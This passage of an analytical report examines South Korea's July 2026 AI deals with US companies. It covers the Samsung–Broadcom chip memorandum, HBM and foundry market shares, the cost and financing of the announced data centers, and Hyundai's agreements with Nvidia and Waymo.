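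In its announcement, Samsung (2026) says it would supply HBM and other memory for Broadcom's next AI accelerators, manufacture Broadcom chips at 2 nanometers and below, and package chips made with the 2-nanometer process. The companies "plan to pursue" the memory supply and expect the packaging to follow from the foundry work. Samsung gives no quantities, prices or yearly amounts. Charlie Kawwas, who heads Broadcom's chip business, adds that the companies aim to combine their strengths in AI infrastructure, but he doesn't mention the $200 billion.

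The companies estimate the value at more than $200 billion "over the next five years through 2030", which is why some reports give the term as five years and others as 2030. The period through 2030 is five years only if it includes all of 2026, in which case the total may include chips that Broadcom bought before the signing. A total of $200 billion averages $40 billion a year over five years, or about $45 billion a year from July 2026 to the end of 2030.

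Some coverage made the deal sound firmer than it was. Kim (2026), in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*, called it a contract, but 조 (2026), in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, reported that Samsung had only begun talks toward memory and foundry contracts, which fits a memorandum of understanding much better.

### How much of the money is for memory

Neither company has disclosed how the $200 billion divides between memory and foundry work. JPMorgan estimates that memory will make up 90 to 95 percent of what Broadcom buys from Samsung over the five years, and foundry wafers 5 to 10 percent, according to 박 (2026), in *브로드컴 AI 매출 1160억달러 전망…삼성전자 HBM·파운드리 '기회'*. If the total is $200 billion, that would be $36 billion to $38 billion of memory and $2 billion to $4 billion of foundry work a year.

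The memory figure is very large for both companies. The research firm Bernstein put Samsung's HBM revenue from all customers at $8.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $35 billion a year at that rate. Broadcom alone would spend that much on Samsung's memory. Its planned purchases would also equal nearly a third of the $116 billion in AI revenue that Citi forecast in August for Broadcom's 2027 fiscal year.

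These sums are possible if HBM prices rise as steeply in 2027 as TrendForce expects, or if Broadcom's sales keep growing for several years after that. The MOU also covers memory other than HBM. But the total would be hard to reach if memory prices or AI spending slumped. Citi warned that slow data center construction and late power connections could push some AI spending into 2028.

### Which Broadcom chips Samsung would make

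Accounts differ on which chips the foundry work will produce. The presidential office said it was for AI chips, 헤럴드경제 reports, but the only 2-nanometer products named in Samsung's announcement are chips for wireless broadband. Nam mentions networking chips for high-speed data. Samsung says its packaging could serve "AI and networking silicon", so AI processors may come later, but it doesn't say it will make Broadcom's accelerators.

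Wireless chips would be easier to start with because they are small. Manufacturing leaves defects across each wafer, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of chips without a defect, is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. If a process leaves 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a chip of half a square centimeter would have a yield of about 90 percent, and an accelerator of 8 square centimeters only about 20 percent. Halving the defects would raise the small chip's yield to 95 percent and the accelerator's to 45 percent.

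Real accelerators do better than this, because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones. Even so, a foundry with mediocre yields can make small chips at a reasonable cost well before it can make large ones.

### Fitting the memory to the processor

Samsung's technical argument for selling all three services together starts with the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of an HBM stack. With a standard stack, the processor needs its own circuits to control which data it fetches and when, as well as space along its edges for thousands of data lines.

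A custom base die can take over some of this work. Suppose an accelerator measures 800 square millimeters, and the circuits that control and connect to its memory occupy 120 of them. If the designer moved half of those circuits into the base dies, the rest of the processor would have 740 square millimeters instead of 680, about 9 percent more, which could hold additional arithmetic units. A more advanced process fits more circuits into the base die and lets them run on less power.

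Samsung makes its 4-nanometer HBM4 base die in its own foundry. SK hynix reportedly buys its base die from TSMC, and Micron uses a design based on its own DRAM technology, according to Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race*. When Samsung (2026) announced HBM4 production in February, it said customers would start receiving samples of custom HBM in 2027. Any custom HBM supply to Broadcom would therefore begin well into the MOU's term.

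### Joining the chips together

Samsung's MOU with Broadcom mentions both 2.5D and 2.3D packaging. In 2.5D packaging, the processor and its memory stacks usually sit on a shared interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. 2.3D packaging usually refers to a similar arrangement with an interposer made from organic material, which is cheaper but can't carry such fine wiring.

Packaging is risky because it comes last. If a manufacturer attaches eight good memory stacks to a good processor and one connection fails, it may have to throw away all nine parts. If different companies made the parts, they also have to work out who caused the failure and who should pay.

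TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes HBM as a business that requires the chip designer, memory maker and foundry to work closely together. Samsung can serve as both memory maker and foundry, and can also do the packaging. Its engineers could change the base die, memory and package together without exchanging confidential designs with a competitor. *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026) reports that the companies hope this will shorten development. Broadcom would also have a single supplier to hold responsible for problems.

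Samsung's HBM4 offers some evidence for the argument. The industry standard is 8 gigabits a second per data line, and Samsung's version runs at 11.7. Across 2,048 lines, that gives each stack about 3 terabytes a second instead of 2. Analysts cited by Financial News (2026) credit Samsung's joint work on memory and logic with meeting customers' demand for 11 gigabits a second.

However, Samsung already owned a memory business, a foundry and packaging plants in the second quarter of 2025, when it had only 15 percent of the HBM market, so owning all three evidently isn't enough if one of them is weak.

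That is also the main risk for Broadcom. If it designed an accelerator for Samsung's 2-nanometer process and yields were lower than expected, it couldn't send the same files to TSMC, because each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits. Broadcom would have to redo much of the design, which could take a year or more. A power cut or labor dispute at Samsung could also stop production of both the processor and its memory. And once Broadcom had committed to a design, Samsung could raise prices more easily.

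Broadcom can avoid most of these risks by buying only the memory. Samsung's HBM works beside a processor made by TSMC, and SK hynix also works with Broadcom on HBM from the early stages of chip design, according to *외인 7조 던졌다"...피멍 든 삼전·하이닉스, 브로드컴이 살릴까* (문, 2026). JPMorgan's estimate suggests that Broadcom will mostly buy memory.

### Samsung's recovery in HBM

The MOU supports one Samsung business that is catching up with its main rival and another that has fallen far behind. The table shows revenue shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. A dash means Counterpoint's figures stop before that quarter.

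| Market and company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM: SK hynix | 58% | 50% | – |
| HBM: Samsung | 21% | 33% | – |
| HBM: Micron | 21% | 18% | – |
| Foundry: TSMC | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Foundry: Samsung | 7% | 6.9% | 6.4% |

Samsung was the first company to ship HBM4 commercially, in February 2026. On May 29, Samsung (2026) announced that it had begun shipping samples of HBM4E, an improved version that runs at up to 16 gigabits a second per line. This was ahead of its February plan to start sampling in the second half of the year. TrendForce's *Samsung Starts Shipping Industry-First HBM4E Samples 3 Months After HBM4 Ramp* (2026) notes that HBM4E uses the same DRAM process and 4-nanometer base die as HBM4, which should make mass production easier. But the sample shipments don't show that Broadcom or anyone else has placed a large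 order.

SK hynix had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, according to a TrendForce analysis described in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The article also reports Bernstein's estimate that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against $7.6 billion.

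At least part of that apparent reversal comes from a different way of measuring. Bernstein worked from export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages HBM. Its growth rates imply that the two companies were already almost level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, whereas Counterpoint put SK hynix 50 percent ahead of Samsung. Both sources agree that Samsung was growing faster, and the bank UBS expects it to ship slightly more HBM than SK hynix in 2027, with 41 percent of the market's total capacity against 39 percent.

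Broadcom is important to Samsung because SK hynix has such a strong position at Nvidia. Samsung could sell less HBM to Nvidia than SK hynix does and still become the largest supplier overall if it won enough business from makers of custom chips, such as Broadcom. JPMorgan expects Samsung to remain one of Broadcom's main HBM suppliers.

### Samsung's weakness in foundry work

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives Samsung a foundry share of 5.9 percent in the second quarter, even lower than Counterpoint's figure. That was only half a percentage point ahead of SMIC, China's largest foundry. Samsung's foundry revenue grew to $3.26 billion, but TSMC's was about twelve times as much.

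If spending follows JPMorgan's proportions, Broadcom would add $2 billion to $4 billion a year to Samsung's foundry revenue of about $13 billion. That would raise Samsung's share of the foundry market by only one or two percentage points. The memory sales would also help the foundry a little, since it makes the base die for every HBM4 stack Samsung sells.

Samsung's first 2-nanometer product, the Exynos 2600 phone chip, reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first 2-nanometer device was due in the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's earlier launch is weak evidence of how many of its chips work.

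No official figure for Samsung's 2-nanometer yield is public. The Daily Upside's *Pitted Against Dominant TSMC, Samsung Flexes Memory Muscle to Win Foundry Business* cites a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that put Samsung's foundry yields in 2025 as low as 50 percent, compared with more than 90 percent at TSMC. One can't tell how much of that gap comes from the factories without knowing the process and the size of the chips. Counterpoint Research considered better 2-nanometer yields the key to winning orders in the third quarter of 2026, so yields were evidently still a problem.

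Samsung can afford to keep trying because its memory business is enormously profitable, but its foundry lacks a demanding customer whose success would reassure others. It has used memory to look for one before. In March 2026, it signed a similar MOU with AMD, another designer of AI processors, and promoted its foundry and packaging services alongside HBM4 (AMD, 2026). 虎嗅网's *三星与博通签署2000亿美元合作框架，瞄准AI半导体全栈方案* (2026) suggests watching for when Broadcom sends Samsung a finished 2-nanometer design, which would show that the plan had led to real engineering work.

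### Broadcom's customers have the final say

Broadcom needs more memory and more manufacturing capacity, and Samsung sells both. Tan told SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, that Broadcom's memory needs would probably exceed the available supply, according to Pakistan Today's *South Korea unveils $950 billion AI deals* (2026). Broadcom also depends on TSMC, which makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips (The Next Web, *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom*). TSMC's 3-nanometer lines were fully booked in the second quarter, and Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5 percent. A second foundry would give Broadcom an alternative to TSMC, or at least a stronger negotiating position.

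Broadcom's accelerators are custom products, and a few very large customers buy most of them. Citi forecasts that Broadcom will have $116 billion in AI revenue in 2027, with $90.3 billion of it coming from Google and the developers of large language models.

| Customer | Work with Broadcom |
|---|---|
| Google | Several generations of its TPU |
| Meta | Its own AI accelerators, under an agreement that runs through 2029 |
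| OpenAI | Custom chips to run its GPT models |

Anthropic is also an important user of these chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the company was among the first to use Google's Ironwood TPU.

Samsung's announcement doesn't name any of these companies, and none of them said at the summit that Samsung would make their Broadcom-designed accelerators. Broadcom would almost certainly need their agreement before moving a design to Samsung, because they would suffer most from a delay. Google, for example, could lose far more from a six-month delay to a generation of TPUs than it would save on cheaper wafers. Memory is easier to switch because a customer can test Samsung's HBM with the processor it already uses.

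Anthropic has come closest to using Samsung as a manufacturer. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported talks, not an order, and such a chip might not involve Broadcom. Dario Amodei said at the time of the summit that Anthropic had signed supply deals with both Samsung and SK hynix. He gave no details, so the deals may cover only memory.

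## The data center agreements of July 2026

When he announced the chip total, Kim Yong-beom also said that Korean and American companies would seek to invest jointly in about 5 gigawatts of AI data centers with about 2 million GPUs. He gave no completion date, and neither his office nor the science ministry published a breakdown by project.

Kim's 5-gigawatt figure is probably the part of the June plan's 8.4-gigawatt first phase that now had a foreign partner. He had expected more than half of that phase to take shape during the visit.

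### The projects behind the 5 gigawatts

Kim named three projects with American companies, and The Korea Herald lists a fourth, between SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The table's low count includes only capacity for which the companies gave a number, and uses Naver's 2028 target. The high count treats each "gigawatt-scale" project as one gigawatt and uses Naver's full long-term aim.

| Project | Published capacity | Low count | High count |
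|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | 2 GW | 2 GW |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | "Gigawatt-scale" | – | 1 GW |
| SK Telecom and AWS | "Gigawatt-scale", in the long term | – | 1 GW |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield | 200 MW by 2028, 1 GW eventually | 0.2 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | | 2.2 GW | 5 GW |

Projects with a published figure cover 44 percent of the total. The high count is exactly 5 gigawatts, so officials may have used it to get their number. But SK Group's share of the June plan's first phase was also 5 gigawatts, and the science ministry mentioned that plan when it introduced SK's new agreements, 서 reports. If Kim meant SK's 5 gigawatts, Naver's capacity would be in addition to that.

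The projects may also overlap. Nvidia would supply processors and Anthropic would use them, so a single building could count toward both companies' agreements with SK Telecom. SK's October 2025 partnership with OpenAI also includes a data center in the southwest, according to *'빅테크와 AI 인프라 협력' 늘린 SK… "메가 프로젝트 실행 속도* (임, 2026). However, SK and OpenAI announced no new capacity in San Francisco.

The GPU total is even harder to trace. Only Naver's project has a published GPU count, about 100,000, or 5 percent of the 2 million. Kim's office probably estimated the rest from the planned power. That estimate would be too high if some of the data centers used processors other than GPUs. AWS designs its own AI chips, for example, and Anthropic runs its models partly on Google's TPUs.

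### SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts with Nvidia

SK Telecom would fill its data centers with Vera Rubin systems and still planned to open the first site in 2027, according to the joint announcement by NVIDIA (2026) and SK Group. At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, 2 gigawatts would power 800,000 to 1 million GPUs, compared with the roughly 50,000 SK had planned in October 2025.

Kim said that Nvidia would support the construction and give SK Telecom priority when allocating Vera Rubin systems. Priority could be valuable because a finished data center earns nothing until its processors arrive. Nvidia also planned to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra as early as 2027, so a year's delay could leave SK Telecom selling computing power from older processors than its competitors use.

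The joint announcement doesn't mention priority access. Nobody has published how many systems SK Telecom would get, by when, or ahead of which other customers. Nvidia's "support" is also vague. 임 reports that SK Telecom would seek both GPUs and investment cooperation from Nvidia, but the joint announcement refers only to SK Telecom's own investment. Nvidia named a sum for Naver but not for SK Telecom.

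Converge Digest's *SK Group and NVIDIA Outline $500B-Plus AI Initiative* notes that the companies also left out the sites, construction phases and grid connection plans. Three weeks earlier, on July 5, SK Telecom (2026) had been slightly more specific, saying it would start from the data center it was already building in Ulsan and develop more than 2 gigawatts across the southeast, plus 1 gigawatt in the southwest. Its planned total was 5 gigawatts, which leaves nearly 2 without a stated region.

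It also planned to open those 5 gigawatts in stages from 2029, two years after the first site with Nvidia. The 2027 site will therefore probably provide only a small first part of the 2 gigawatts. American executives at the summit asked the government to issue data center permits faster, and President Lee replied that he would pay attention to speed, according to 송.

### What Anthropic would do

Anthropic could invest in a Korean data center, rent one or do both, but neither Anthropic nor SK has said which. The science ministry lists the agreement as "investment and cooperation" on a gigawatt-scale project, which suggests an investment. SK describes a smaller commitment, in which Anthropic takes part in SK Telecom's data center projects and the two companies discuss the details. The type of document is also uncertain. *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026) calls it a memorandum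 of understanding in the article and a letter of intent in a photo caption.

Anthropic is more likely to be a tenant than a major investor. It needs a lot of computing power, and SK Telecom says it will choose sites partly based on whether it can find "anchor tenants", large customers who commit to a building before it opens.

An anchor tenant helps finance a data center even if it invests nothing in it. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and equip, and a tenant agrees to pay $2 billion a year for eight years whether or not it uses the computers. If electricity and other running costs are $500 million a year, the owner is left with $12 billion over eight years. A bank can lend most of the $10 billion against that income if it trusts the tenant to pay. Without the tenant, repayment would depend on the future price of computing.

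SK Telecom made a strategic investment in Anthropic in 2023 (Kim, 2026, *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic*). Its stake had a book value of 3.5 trillion won at the end of June 2026, according to 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*. The investment has been very profitable, but the stake would pay for only about 5 percent of a one-gigawatt data center. In mid-November, 전 found no confirmation that the companies had agreed on how much computing Anthropic would use or for how long.

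### What Naver's $10 billion would buy

Nvidia described Naver's agreement as an expansion of one data center, Naver's site in Sejong, from the 55 megawatts announced in June to 200 megawatts by 2028. Kim described the same project as a $10 billion "global AI factory", which sounds like data centers in several countries, but Nvidia's description is the better guide to what the money covers.

"Global" refers mainly to the customers. The Miami Herald reports that Naver had said in June it would use Sejong to serve demand from elsewhere in Asia and beyond. It planned to reach 100 megawatts there before the end of 2027. Data centers abroad would come later. *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로* (정, 2026) describes Sejong as the hub from which Naver would gradually expand overseas.

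The $10 billion figure also fits Sejong much better than a worldwide network. For 200 megawatts, it equals $50 billion per gigawatt, close to SK Telecom's estimate of 70 trillion won, or about $48 billion. At either rate, Naver's eventual goal of 1 gigawatt would cost about five times what it announced in July. The money probably covers all 200 megawatts, including the original 55. If it covered only the additional 145, the cost would be about $69 billion per gigawatt, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates.

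The $10 billion combines an investment in Naver with funding for the data center project. Nvidia would pay $1 billion for 7.24 million new Naver shares, a 4.5 percent stake, according to *Naver Makes a $10 Billion Bet on AI Infrastructure* (Lee, 2026). That money would go to the company as a whole, which also runs a search engine and an online shopping business. Brookfield would provide up to $9 billion for GPUs and data center space. Naver would pay any remaining costs, so the project could cost more than $10 billion.

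The presidential office called Brookfield's July agreement an infrastructure supply contract, but NVIDIA (2026) described what Brookfield had signed as a "nonbinding term sheet". Nvidia also made its own investment conditional on Naver securing at least $9 billion in committed financing from elsewhere. Neither Brookfield nor Nvidia therefore had to pay anything yet. Naver and Brookfield signed a full contract on October 27, which met Nvidia's condition.

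A $1 billion investment by Nvidia could help bring in several billion dollars of sales, because much of Brookfield's $9 billion would go toward buying Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia would also own part of its customer. Naver's cloud business was also discussing a partnership in which Nvidia would jointly run the data center business. But if demand for computing were weak, Nvidia's sales and the value of its Naver shares would probably both fall.

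### Power per GPU

Kim's totals work out to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, and the Sejong figures in Nvidia's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* work out to 2 kilowatts. Both are well above the power rating of a single Nvidia B300 chip, about 1.4 kilowatts. Naver plans to use B300s alongside Vera Rubin systems.

The rest of the power goes to everything that keeps the GPU working. A server also contains central processors, which prepare the data, and their memory. Switches and optical links connect each GPU to thousands of others, because a large model is spread over many of them. Storage systems hold the training data and the models. The site loses some electricity when it converts high-voltage power from the grid into the low voltage that chips use. Pumps, fans and chillers use power to remove the heat.

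For example, suppose the GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts and its share of the other computing equipment draws 0.5. If cooling and conversion losses add 15 percent to that 1.9 kilowatts, the site needs about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, which is between Kim's figure and Naver's.

The gap between 2 and 2.5 kilowatts could have several minor causes. Kim's numbers are round, and 4.5 gigawatts with 2.2 million GPUs, for example, would give almost exactly Naver's ratio. Some data center companies also count all the power a site can draw, while others count only what reaches the computers. If Kim used the broader measure and Naver the narrower one, an overhead of 25 percent would explain the whole difference. The ratio also depends on the mix of GPUs, since Vera Rubin GPUs draw more power than B300s.

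Power efficiency matters more than the ratio suggests, because a site's grid connection is hard to enlarge. Once Naver has 200 megawatts, it can sell more computing only by getting more from each megawatt. Nvidia therefore promotes DSX, its standard data center design, for its AI output per megawatt.

### What 5 gigawatts would cost

SK Telecom's estimate of about 70 trillion won per gigawatt is the most useful, because it comes from the company that would build most of the capacity and reflects the recent rise in memory prices. By that estimate, 5 gigawatts would cost 350 trillion won, or about $240 billion at the exchange rate Kim used for the chip deals.

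Two other figures give a slightly lower cost for 5 gigawatts, $225 billion to $230 billion. SK Telecom planned to spend about 1,000 trillion won on 15 gigawatts by 2035, according to *SKT “15GW 규모 AIDC 짓겠다…AI 연산 수출국으로 도약* (박, 2026). That is 67 trillion won per gigawatt. The government's first phase works out to about 65 trillion won per gigawatt. The three estimates aren't fully independent, since SK supplied much of the government's plan, but Naver's $50 billion per gigawatt points to a similar cost.

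| Basis | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, typical one-gigawatt site | 70 trillion won | 350 trillion won |
| SK Telecom, 15 GW by 2035 | 67 trillion won | 333 trillion won |
| Government, first phase | 65 trillion won | 327 trillion won |
| Naver, 200 MW for $10 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |

SK Telecom's estimate comes to about 175 million won ($120,000) for each of the 2 million GPUs, including the GPU itself and its share of the building and all other costs. Naver's figures come to $100,000 per GPU, which is lower almost entirely because Naver assumes each GPU uses less power.

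Electricity adds little to this cost. A GPU that accounts for 2.5 kilowatts around the clock uses about 22,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If power costs 180 won per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill is about 4 million won. Spreading the 175 million won over six years gives about 29 million won a year, more than seven times the electricity bill. Expensive electricity is therefore a much smaller problem for a data center owner than a year's delay in getting power.

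These costs also cover only the first set of equipment. The building and power connection can last for decades, but the owner would probably want to replace the GPUs long before then. If memory accounts for about 35 percent of these costs, as in Vivek Arya's estimate for AI infrastructure generally, 5 gigawatts of data centers would contain about $85 billion of memory. SK hynix and Samsung would probably supply much of it, so high memory prices would help them but make South Korea's data centers more expensive.

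### Who would own, finance and rent the capacity

Naver's project has the clearest structure. A new company owned entirely by Brookfield would buy the GPUs and other infrastructure. Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud would rent the computing power from that company and sell it to customers. *Naver taps Brookfield for up to US$9 billion in data center financing* (Wang, 2026) calls this arrangement "asset-light" because Naver would run the business without buying most of the equipment. *18조원 지급보증 안은 네이버···AI 팩토리 고객 확보가 성패 가른다* (유, 2026) explains that Naver could also add GPUs as demand grew, though the business would need outside customers to stay profitable.

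Naver would still carry much of the risk. Under the October contract, it guarantees up to 18.74 trillion won of Naver Cloud's payments through 2034, about 65 percent of Naver's equity, according to *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약* (김, 2026). The guarantee is roughly one and a half times what Brookfield would invest, so Brookfield could recover its money and earn a return even if Naver Cloud got into financial trouble. Naver will also consolidate the new company in its accounts, despite owning none of its shares, because accounting rules treat Naver as controlling it.

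Naver says the guarantee involves no actual spending, and that Naver Cloud's fees will depend on its revenue. If that holds in every case, a slump would be much less dangerous. But the payment obligation lasts six years for each batch of equipment, while Naver's first American customer committed to only four or five years (전, 2026, *최수연이 내세운 ‘2조 AI 수주’...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다*). Naver hasn't disclosed whether Naver Cloud would owe a minimum fee if the equipment stood idle after that customer's commitment ended.

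SK Telecom's projects are at an earlier stage. The company would lead their design, construction and operation, and expects to pay for them with its own money, investment from partners, long-term customer contracts and loans tied to each project. Its own contribution will probably be a small share of the total. W.Media's *SK Telecom approves AI data center subsidiary* reports a planned investment of $500 million by 2030 in connection with SK Hyper, the subsidiary that will develop the data centers. That is about 1 percent of the cost of one gigawatt of capacity.

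| Project | Owner | Sources of money | Likely users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield | A company owned by Brookfield | Up to $9 billion from Brookfield, and the rest from Naver, including Nvidia's $1 billion | Naver Cloud's customers, including AI companies in South Korea and the US |
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Not announced, probably SK Telecom or a company it sets up with investors | SK Telecom, partners and lenders | Korean companies, then customers elsewhere in Asia |
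| SK Telecom and Anthropic | Not announced | The same, possibly with money from Anthropic | Probably Anthropic |
| SK Telecom and AWS | Not announced | Not announced | Probably AWS and its cloud customers |

Foreign companies could therefore be the main users of data centers that the government presents as part of South Korea's rise in AI. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, since their rent would pay for construction that Korean demand alone might not support. But Korean developers can't use the gigawatt that Anthropic rents for eight years, and none of the July announcements reserves a share of capacity for them.

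## The agreements on robots, self-driving cars, business software and research

Some of the smaller agreements from the summit offer Korean developers more than the data centers do. Nvidia would pay for computing at a Korean university laboratory and help Hyundai Motor Group supply robots to other laboratories, and Samsung SDS would help Korean companies use Anthropic's Claude. 헤럴드경제 reports that Kim Yong-beom presented the Hyundai and Samsung SDS agreements alongside the chip deals. These two agreements are not part of the $950 billion. Only the university laboratory has a published price.

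| Agreement | Type | Published sum | Signs of work by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Nvidia: robot platform | Plan for joint development | None | Related simulation work, but no reported release |
| Hyundai and Nvidia: 50,000 GPUs | Supply agreement, announced in 2025 | None | Data center due from 2029 |
| Hyundai and Waymo: robotaxis | Multiyear partnership from 2024 | None, though one press report suggested $2.5 billion | Deliveries starting in the fourth quarter |
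| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | Strategic partnership agreement | None | Claude in use at 20 Samsung companies |
| Nvidia and KAIST: laboratory | Research collaboration | $300 million | None reported since the July launch |
| Nvidia, KAIST and Seoul National University: technology centers | Plans | None | None reported |

### A shared robot for Korean laboratories

Hyundai and Nvidia plan to develop a "Robot Reference Platform" for universities, research institutes and startups. According to Hyundai Motor Group (2026), users would get research robots and a standard set of hardware and software for developing and testing AI on them. Hyundai didn't say which robots it would supply, how many, at what price or when.

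Before a laboratory can teach a robot to sort parts, it normally has to choose the motors, cameras and computer, write software to connect them, and build a simulation that behaves like the real machine. If another laboratory gets better results with a different robot, it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from the method or the robot. If both laboratories used the same robot, they could compare methods directly and share programs and training data.

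Nvidia released its own reference design in October 2026, which gives some idea of what the Korean platform might contain. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) lists a humanoid robot, datasets, software for running trained models on the robot, and an updated system for teaching robots new skills. It is unknown how much of this Hyundai's platform will use.

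Small companies and research institutes probably won't have to train a robot's AI from scratch. Nvidia's head of robotics, Deepu Talla, said in November that they could start from Nvidia's open models and simulation tools, then add their own data and about 10 to 20 percent more computing, iNews24 reports. The extra computing could still be expensive for a startup if the original model took a lot of computing to train.

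Nvidia has an interest in the project because developers who learn on its tools are more likely to buy its robot computers later. Hyundai could gain manufacturing customers, because its planned robot factories at Saemangeum would also make robots for smaller companies that don't know how to manufacture them. A startup might develop a robot on the shared platform and then pay Hyundai to build it. The factories are part of a 9 trillion won project called Saemangeum AI Valley. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported this investment in June, valuing it at $5.9 billion.

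Hyundai's best-known robot, the humanoid Atlas, may have little to do with the platform. Its maker, the Hyundai subsidiary Boston Dynamics, is working with Google DeepMind on the robot's AI. Hyundai plans to have a US factory that can make up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028, and to use Atlas first at its car plant in Georgia.

By November, Hyundai and Nvidia were testing robot tasks on virtual copies of car production lines, according to *엔비디아 "韓, 피지컬 AI 핵심 역할"…SK·현대차·두산·LG와 AI 팩토리 협력* (권, 2026). This lets engineers check whether a robot would hit a conveyor belt before they run it in a real factory. But Hyundai had already described the same kind of testing in October 2025, in AAP's *Hyundai Motor Group Announces NVIDIA Blackwell AI Factory*, so the testing is little evidence of progress on the shared platform.

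Talla also said that self-driving cars and mobile warehouse robots had reached early commercial use, while general-purpose humanoids with five-fingered hands still needed considerable research. If he is right, it makes sense for Hyundai to give robots to universities, but doing so won't produce many useful humanoids by 2028, the government's target date.

### How the GPUs and the driving computer fit together

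Hyundai would use Nvidia's GPUs to train its driving AI and Nvidia's car computer to run it. Training takes place in a data center, where thousands of GPUs process recordings from many cars. Hyundai then installs the trained model in each car. The car's computer has to spot a pedestrian and brake within a fraction of a second, using little power and without waiting for a reply from a data center. When the model handles a situation badly, Hyundai can collect the recordings and use them to train a better version.

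Nvidia describes DRIVE Hyperion, its system for cars, as a development platform that combines the DRIVE AGX computer with a safety-certified operating system. Hyundai is also standardizing its cars' sensors around Nvidia's technology. A model trained with cameras in one position may do worse with cameras in another, so a common arrangement lets Hyundai combine data from Hyundai and Kia cars with data from its software company, 42dot, and its robotaxi company, Motional.

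The companies had agreed on most of this before the summit. On March 16, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Hyundai and Kia would use its DRIVE Hyperion platform for "Level 2+" systems, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver must stay alert, and for Level 4 robotaxis, which need no driver within a defined area. Hyundai's first mass-produced car with the Level 2+ system is due in 2028, according to Hyundai Motor Company (2026).

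Nvidia and Hyundai had already announced the 50,000 GPUs in October 2025. In July, Hyundai called the deal a supply agreement, which sounds firmer than most of the summit's documents, but it gave no price or delivery schedule. Hyundai plans a 100-megawatt data center at Saemangeum with room for more than 50,000 GPUs, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU, the same as at Naver's site in Sejong.

That data center won't open until 2029. The agreement is for Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Vera Rubin, and Nvidia plans to release at least two newer products by the time the center opens. Hyundai may install the Blackwells elsewhere first or exchange part of the order for newer models, but it hasn't said which GPUs will go to Saemangeum.

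The size of the site is also unclear. Two weeks before Hyundai gave the 100-megawatt figure, its technology chief, Jin Eun-sook, said the company had chosen a 500-megawatt site for a data center due by 2030 (설, 2026, *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보*). The 100 megawatts could be a first stage. The full 500 megawatts would power about 250,000 GPUs, far more than the July agreement covers.

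### Building robotaxis for Waymo

Hyundai would build Ioniq 5 electric cars in Georgia for Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo doesn't make its own cars. The Korean government calls the arrangement an autonomous vehicle "foundry", which KED Global explains as contract manufacturing. The comparison with chips is loose, because a chip foundry makes its customer's design, whereas Hyundai is adapting a car it already sells.

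The adaptations mainly compensate for the absence of a driver. A driver can still turn the wheel by hand if the power steering fails, but a robotaxi needs a second steering system that takes over automatically. It also needs backups for its brakes, power supply and communications. Its doors must be powered because a passenger who left a manual door open could strand the car.

Hyundai then sends the cars to the auto supplier Magna, which installs Waymo's sensors and computers. A Hyundai manager said the company does about 90 percent of the work, according to CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Partners With Waymo To Produce An IONIQ 5 Robotaxi* (2026). Waymo supplies the driving software and runs the taxi service.

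Waymo (2024) announced its partnership with Hyundai in October 2024, almost two years before Kim presented the foundry plan in San Francisco. Neither company has published a firm order. *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* (Popa, 2026) reports that Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, spoke in September of "tens of thousands" of cars. In February, Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5* (2026) relayed a report of 50,000 cars by 2028 at around $50,000 each, or about $2.5 billion in total.

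Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in September, so 50,000 would be roughly 12 times that fleet. But WardsAuto reports that Uber has a similarly large plan, to add up to 50,000 Rivian robotaxis to its network. Hyundai Motor would receive the $2.5 billion over several years, and the total would equal about 2 percent of its revenue in one year.

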